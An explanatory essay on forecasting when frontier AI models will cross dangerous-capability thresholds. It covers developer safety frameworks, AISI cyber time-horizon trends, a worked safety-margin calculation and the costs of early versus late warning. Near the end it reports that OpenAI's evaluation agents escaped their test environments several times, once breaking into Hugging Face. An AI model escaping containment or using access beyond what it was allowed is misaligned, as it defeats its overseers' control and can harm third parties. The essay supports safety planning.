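A forecast of a dangerous capability is meant to give developers and governments time to prepare before a model can, for example, carry out serious cyberattacks or help a novice make a biological weapon. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" level for a risk until safeguards sufficiently reduce that risk. At "Critical", the level above, the safeguards must already work during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model, so it would be too late to start building them after a finished model fails a safety test.

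### How current frameworks use trends and margins

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines critical capability levels, at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Google sets an alert threshold below each level to flag that a model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. The distance between the two is a "safety buffer". When a model reaches the alert threshold, Google works out how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response plan. If progress speeds up so much that the buffer looks too small, Google may test more often or move the threshold.

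In principle, the rate of progress therefore affects how early the warning comes. But the framework says only that Google "may" make these changes, and it gives no formula for the size of the buffer.

OpenAI applies its margin when it judges whether a model has passed a threshold. According to its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and EU law, the company has treated models as past a threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also requires a margin. The assessment before release must allow for gaps and limits in the model evaluations, according to *EU's General Purpose AI Code*, a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin.

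The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes the trend in AI cyber capability to help governments prepare. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, uses an 80% time horizon for cyber tasks. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this horizon doubled every 8 months. By February 2026, the estimate was 4.7 months. Two new models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded both trends.

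The November and February rates give planners very different dates for an eight-hour horizon. AISI put the horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, at 16 minutes. Reaching eight hours from there takes 4.9 doublings, which would take 39 months at the November rate and 23 at the February rate. By May 2026, Mythos Preview was completing all six of AISI's tasks longer than eight hours on every attempt. Six tasks are too few to establish an eight-hour horizon, but the result makes both dates look far too late. AISI warns that its curve is not a prediction and that the evidence doesn't show when AI will reach any particular threshold.

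Anthropic uses a trend to check whether AI has begun to speed up AI research, a different danger. Its system card for Mythos Preview includes, among its tests of autonomy, the model's trajectory on a capability index. The company fitted a line to eight of its earlier frontier models and found a slope of 13.6 points a year. According to figures quoted in a comment on *Over eight months of progress in two*, Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the line, about five months of progress at that rate, while the later Claude Opus 4.7 was only 1.0 point above it.

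The size of the acceleration depends on where the analyst puts the break. In *Section 2*, a set of notes on the system card, the ratio of the new slope to the old ranges from 1.86 to 4.3. Anthropic concluded that AI had not caused the speed-up, partly because it could trace the gains to human research. Google has a critical level that depends on the same kind of evidence. A model reaches that level once its use has made AI progress substantially faster than the historical rate, and a trend can show such a change only after it has happened.

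### Turning a back-test error into a margin

None of these documents converts forecast error into months, but the calculation is short. Suppose the best score on an invented test of dangerous cyber skills is 40%, experts judge that 60% would mean serious help for attackers, and the logit of the frontier score rises by 1.2 a year. The logits of 40% and 60% are −0.405 and +0.405, so

time to threshold = 0.81 / 1.2 = 0.68 years, or about 8 months

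For the error, take the RMSE of 0.095 that Pimpale and colleagues found when they predicted scores from release date through Elo. Near 60%, a change of one logit is worth 0.24 on the 0-to-1 scale, which gives

error in logits = 0.095 / 0.24 = 0.40

error in time = 0.40 / 1.2 = 0.33 years, or about 4 months

The forecast crossing is therefore 8 months away, give or take 4. If the errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero, the model has about a one in six chance of crossing the threshold before month 4, and a one in twenty chance of crossing it within seven weeks.

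The same figures give an alert threshold of the kind Google describes. If the next full assessment is six months away, the score is expected to rise by 0.6 logits by then, so the alert must be set no higher than 45%. Allowing another 0.40 logits for forecast error lowers that limit to 36%. The invented model already scores above 36%, although the central forecast still puts the dangerous level eight months away.

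### Why four months is too little

The RMSE comes from open models answering general questions, and some of the test rounds covered only about two months, while the forecast in the example covers eight. Errors from random steps double when the lead time quadruples, so if an RMSE of 0.095 is typical of a two-month forecast, the margin of error at eight months could be about eight months instead of four, which is as long as the forecast itself. Part of the RMSE is measurement noise, which doesn't grow with lead time, but errors in the slope grow faster than errors from random steps.

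The calculation also takes the slope, the current score and the threshold as given. The table changes one of them at a time.

| Change to the example | Months to the threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 8.1 |
| Pace doubles immediately | 4.1 |
| Sudden jump of 0.87 logits | 0 |
| True current score is one standard error higher, on a 40-task test | 5.0 |
| True current score is one standard error lower, on a 40-task test | 11.5 |
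| Serious help begins at 50% | 4.1 |
| Serious help begins at 70% | 12.5 |

Both the faster pace and the jump are plausible. The slope of Epoch AI's capability index nearly doubled in 2024. On GPQA Diamond, the record score, corrected for guessing, rose from 39% to 60% on the day o1-preview appeared, which is nearly the whole distance in the example. Tests of dangerous skills measure the same models, so the evidence of trend breaks on general benchmarks applies to them too.

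The score series for dangerous skills are usually shorter, though. AISI's trend is based on a small number of models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* partly avoids this problem by combining about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index, on which Mythos Preview was a major advance. Most of those benchmarks measure how well a model builds exploits, only one part of an attack.

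Elicitation is a bigger problem for dangerous capabilities than for general benchmarks, because an attacker may try harder than the tester did. Google makes this point about misuse, and OpenAI treats the result of a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. AISI limits each model to 2.5 million tokens per task so that results stay comparable over time. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. In its larger tests it allows up to 100 million tokens, and performance would probably still improve beyond that. Newer models gain the most from extra tokens, so the 2.5 million limit probably makes the measured trend too flat as well as too low.

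A developer that has tested a model once can't treat the result as final. After its first report, AISI received a newer version of Mythos Preview that did better, though no new model had been released.

The test sets are also small. A model that succeeds on all six of AISI's longest tasks could still have a true success rate as low as 61% on tasks of that kind, at 95% confidence, and one that fails all six could have a rate as high as 39%. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and relies on estimates for the rest. It has few timings for the six longest.

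The threshold is the hardest part to transfer. A forecast for a general benchmark has a target score, but Google defines its critical level for cyber as enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". OpenAI's middle tier for biological and chemical weapons depends on how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. No score measures either directly, so the 60% in the example is an expert's guess about where such harm begins. The last two rows of the table show that an uncertainty of 10 points either way in that threshold matters as much as the forecast error.

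OpenAI uses its automated tests mainly to rule danger out. A low score can show that a model is below a threshold, but OpenAI needs more evidence after a high score, such as attempts by human experts to misuse the model. AISI's tests are also limited because its simulated company networks are small and undefended, and the attacker starts with access to them.

### The case for short-range forecasts

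Someone has to decide when safeguards should be ready, and doing so without a forecast usually amounts to assuming that models will stay as they are. That assumption has led to large errors. On Cybench, a forecast that repeated the last record would have missed by about three times as much as the fitted curve, and the curve's own error was large.

Cyber skills are also no longer at the bottom of the scale, where extrapolation works worst. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found in December 2025 that models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks half the time, up from just over 10% in early 2024. Two separate sets of tasks gave similar rates of progress. AISI estimated a doubling every 4.7 months in February 2026, and it calculates 4.2 months from METR's results on software tasks since late 2024. AISI's own figure stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when it left out any one model.

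That last check is less reassuring than it looks, because it can't show whether the next model will follow the same pace, and the next two models did not. The agreement with METR is better evidence, but the two sets of tasks cover many of the same models, so both would fail to detect the same change in training.

Extrapolation can still inform planning, and it is most useful for decisions that a moderate error wouldn't change. If safeguards take half a year to build and the forecast crossing is eight months away with a wide margin of error, a planner would start building them now, and would do the same if the forecast were six months or ten.

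### Tasks that models cannot yet do

In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an essay published by Epoch AI, Erdil (2025) accepts that extrapolation is often the more reliable way to predict the rate of progress on tasks that AI already does with some competence. But Erdil objects to using it for tasks that AI does very badly or cannot do at all. Forecasters who start from current abilities tend to imagine a better version of current systems, and Erdil gives several examples of this approach failing.

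In an influential 2013 economics paper, Frey and Osborne assumed that computers would be good at whatever a programmer could specify in explicit rules. After deep learning overturned that idea, others described AI as a machine for cheap predictions, just before models began to write text and produce images. A 2016 table of what AI could do, by the AI researcher Andrew Ng, did not include question answering, reading comprehension, image generation, programming or mathematics.

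The objection matters for safety because the most dangerous capability thresholds describe things that no earlier model could do. The choice of curve also changes the forecast much more at low scores. In the invented example, a straight line and a logistic curve with the same current pace reach 60% within a week of each other, because both start at 40%. If they started at 5%, with the logit still rising by 1.2 a year, the logistic curve would take 2.8 years to reach 60% and the straight line would take 9.6. If scores were still at zero, neither method would have a slope to extend.

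No model had completed "Cooling Tower", one of AISI's two simulated network attacks, until recently, when the newer version of Mythos Preview did so in 3 of 10 attempts. Before that, a forecaster who recorded only completed attacks would have had only zeros to extrapolate from.

One reply is to measure progress within the task. AISI's other simulated attack, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, and AISI counts how many each model completes, so the count can rise before any model completes the whole attack. However, a small improvement in reliability per step can greatly increase the share of attacks completed. If a model succeeds at each step independently 90% of the time, it completes all 32 in only 3% of attempts, compared with 52% if it succeeds at each step 98% of the time. A forecaster who knows this can use the smooth trend in step counts to predict the jump in completed attacks, but only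 if no single step is much harder than the others.

Step counts don't help with a skill that nobody has thought to test. Erdil instead estimates how much compute a task should need, using the human brain as proof that it can be done. Developers already have as much training compute as a brain uses by the age of 30, about 10²⁴ FLOP, and enough data for most tasks, but they lack a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. Erdil assumes that the compute needed to find one is equally likely to fall at any order of magnitude between the total spent so far, perhaps 10³⁰ FLOP, and an upper limit of 10⁴⁵. A thousandfold increase by 2030 covers three of those fifteen orders of magnitude, which gives a 20% chance of human-level AI by then. Erdil halves this to 10% to allow for the model being wrong, but says the true figure is probably higher.

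This reasoning is a useful corrective to forecasts that treat an untested ability as decades away, but it can't replace them for planning. Its answer depends almost entirely on the upper limit. With a limit of 10³⁵ FLOP instead of 10⁴⁵, it gives 60% before the halving. That probability is for human-level AI in general, so it is little help in predicting when a model will first be able to break into hardened computer systems. Erdil's examples mostly concern changes over several years, so they are stronger evidence against a five-year forecast than a six-month one.

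I think Erdil is right about what to test, and I think this matters more than the 10%. Developers need to look for dangerous skills that no model has yet shown, because a trend line covers only skills that someone already measures.

### How much noise a planner can tolerate

Another objection is that the measures are too noisy even for tasks that models can do. METR's original suite had only 14 tasks that take a person between one and four hours, and the best models' horizons moved through that range for much of 2025. Critics argue that a model's horizon is easy to shift with so few tasks, especially since METR had published descriptions of the tasks and developers could train on similar ones.

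In January 2026, one of the main researchers behind METR's time horizon measure accepted much of this in METR's account of its limitations. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and the researcher had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. At a doubling time of 4.3 months, these two values are almost four months of progress apart, and the ends of the interval are fifteen months apart.

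The horizon also differs between kinds of task. It is 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on vision than for software tasks, a lag of about two years at the same rate of growth. A forecaster therefore can't apply a horizon measured on software to, say, laboratory work in biology. A 50% horizon also doesn't show what a model can do reliably. Measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks for each range of task lengths, with almost no faulty ones, while METR's original paper had about 170 tasks in all.

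METR argues in its defence that the long-run slope matters more than any one model's horizon. The tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000, so even an error that grows with task length would hardly change the doubling time. The researcher still holds that the horizon doubles every six to seven months and will reach one month in 2030.

That defence holds for the long-run trend but doesn't help much with a safety margin, which depends on the current level and the recent pace. The same account reports that horizons had grown about sixfold in the previous nine months, doubling every 3.5 months, roughly twice as fast as the long-run trend. It also acknowledges that most of the longer tasks have no human timings, so METR could be misjudging how much progress accelerated in 2025. For forecasts much further ahead, it cites a model of AI timelines in which one poorly known parameter can move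 the predicted arrival of the first automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

### The cost of warning too early or too late

The right margin depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Suppose every month of having safeguards in place before they are needed costs a, and every month of needing them without having them costs b. The expected cost is lowest when

acceptable chance of being late = a / (a + b)

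If being a month late is as bad as being a month early, the developer should plan for the central forecast of 8.1 months. If it is 19 times as bad, the developer should accept only a 5% chance of being late. The table applies this to the example, using the 4-month error and then an 8-month error.

| Cost of a month late, relative to a month early | Acceptable chance of being late | Safeguards ready by month, 4-month error | Safeguards ready by month, 8-month error |
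|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| 4 | 20% | 4.8 | 1.4 |
| 9 | 10% | 3.0 | Now |
| 19 | 5% | 1.6 | Now |

Being late can do great harm. OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The formula assumes that harm rises evenly with each month, which is too simple for the risk of one catastrophic event, but it shows how quickly the lead time shrinks when being late is worse than being early.

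Acting early also has drawbacks. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its compute use. Google argues that for cyber, the highest levels of security are probably not worth the harm to innovation, because society can adapt and automate its defences. It accepts that harm for a model that could fully automate the work of its AI researchers. Google also holds that its recommended security levels will do little good unless the whole field adopts them, which weakens the case for one company to act long before the others.

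Restrictions can also keep useful tools from the people defending computer systems. A developer that treats every threshold as crossed unless it can prove otherwise will overstate danger most often where its tests are worst. If nearly every model counts as dangerous, the levels no longer help anyone set priorities. Longer and harder tests reduce this problem because they let the developer show that more models are below the thresholds.

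### Acting on scores as well as forecasts

A straight line and a logistic curve nearly agree in the middle of the scale, so a forecaster has to vary the assumed rate of progress as well as the curve's shape. In the example, slopes of 0.8, 1.2 and 2.4 logits a year put the crossing 12, 8 and 4 months away. That range reflects the uncertainty better than the narrow one from fitting several shapes to the same recent scores.

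Refitting then narrows or moves the range as new models appear. The central forecast for month 3 is a score of 47%. If a new model scores 52%, the remaining time falls to about three months at the old pace or two at the new one, instead of the five the original forecast would have left. AISI's estimate of the doubling time fell from 8 months to 4.7 in one quarter, so a forecast that a developer revises once a year could be badly out of date for most of the year.

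A measured score can also trigger action without any forecast. On 7 August 2026, after a few days of tests, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was still developing (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). All its earlier models had been at High or below. The company paused some internal work, isolated its test environments and restricted the model's access to networks and tools. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* still called the evidence preliminary. On 1 September, the company announced in *Path to Astra* that the model met the Critical threshold.

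The precaution turned out to be justified, but it came only 25 days before the final verdict. A trend in OpenAI's published risk levels could hardly have given an earlier date, because repeated High ratings don't show how close a model is to Critical. Survey respondents had already done no better than chance at predicting changes in those levels. To forecast the next change, outsiders would need each model's underlying test scores.

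Another weakness of measured triggers is that the model has to exist before anyone can test it. In the three weeks before the announcement about Astra, OpenAI's evaluation agents had escaped from their test environments at least three times, once breaking into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI had lowered some safeguards for those tests. A developer that waits for a high score before securing its test environment may therefore act too late, even if it never releases the model.

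A developer can use a forecast to decide when to secure that environment and start building other safeguards, and a measured score to decide when to restrict or pause a model. In the invented example, the developer would start building once the early end of the forecast range was no further away than the time needed to build the safeguards, or once any model passed 36%, whichever came first. Because better prompts and tools can raise an existing model's score, the developer would have to keep retesting both old and new models.
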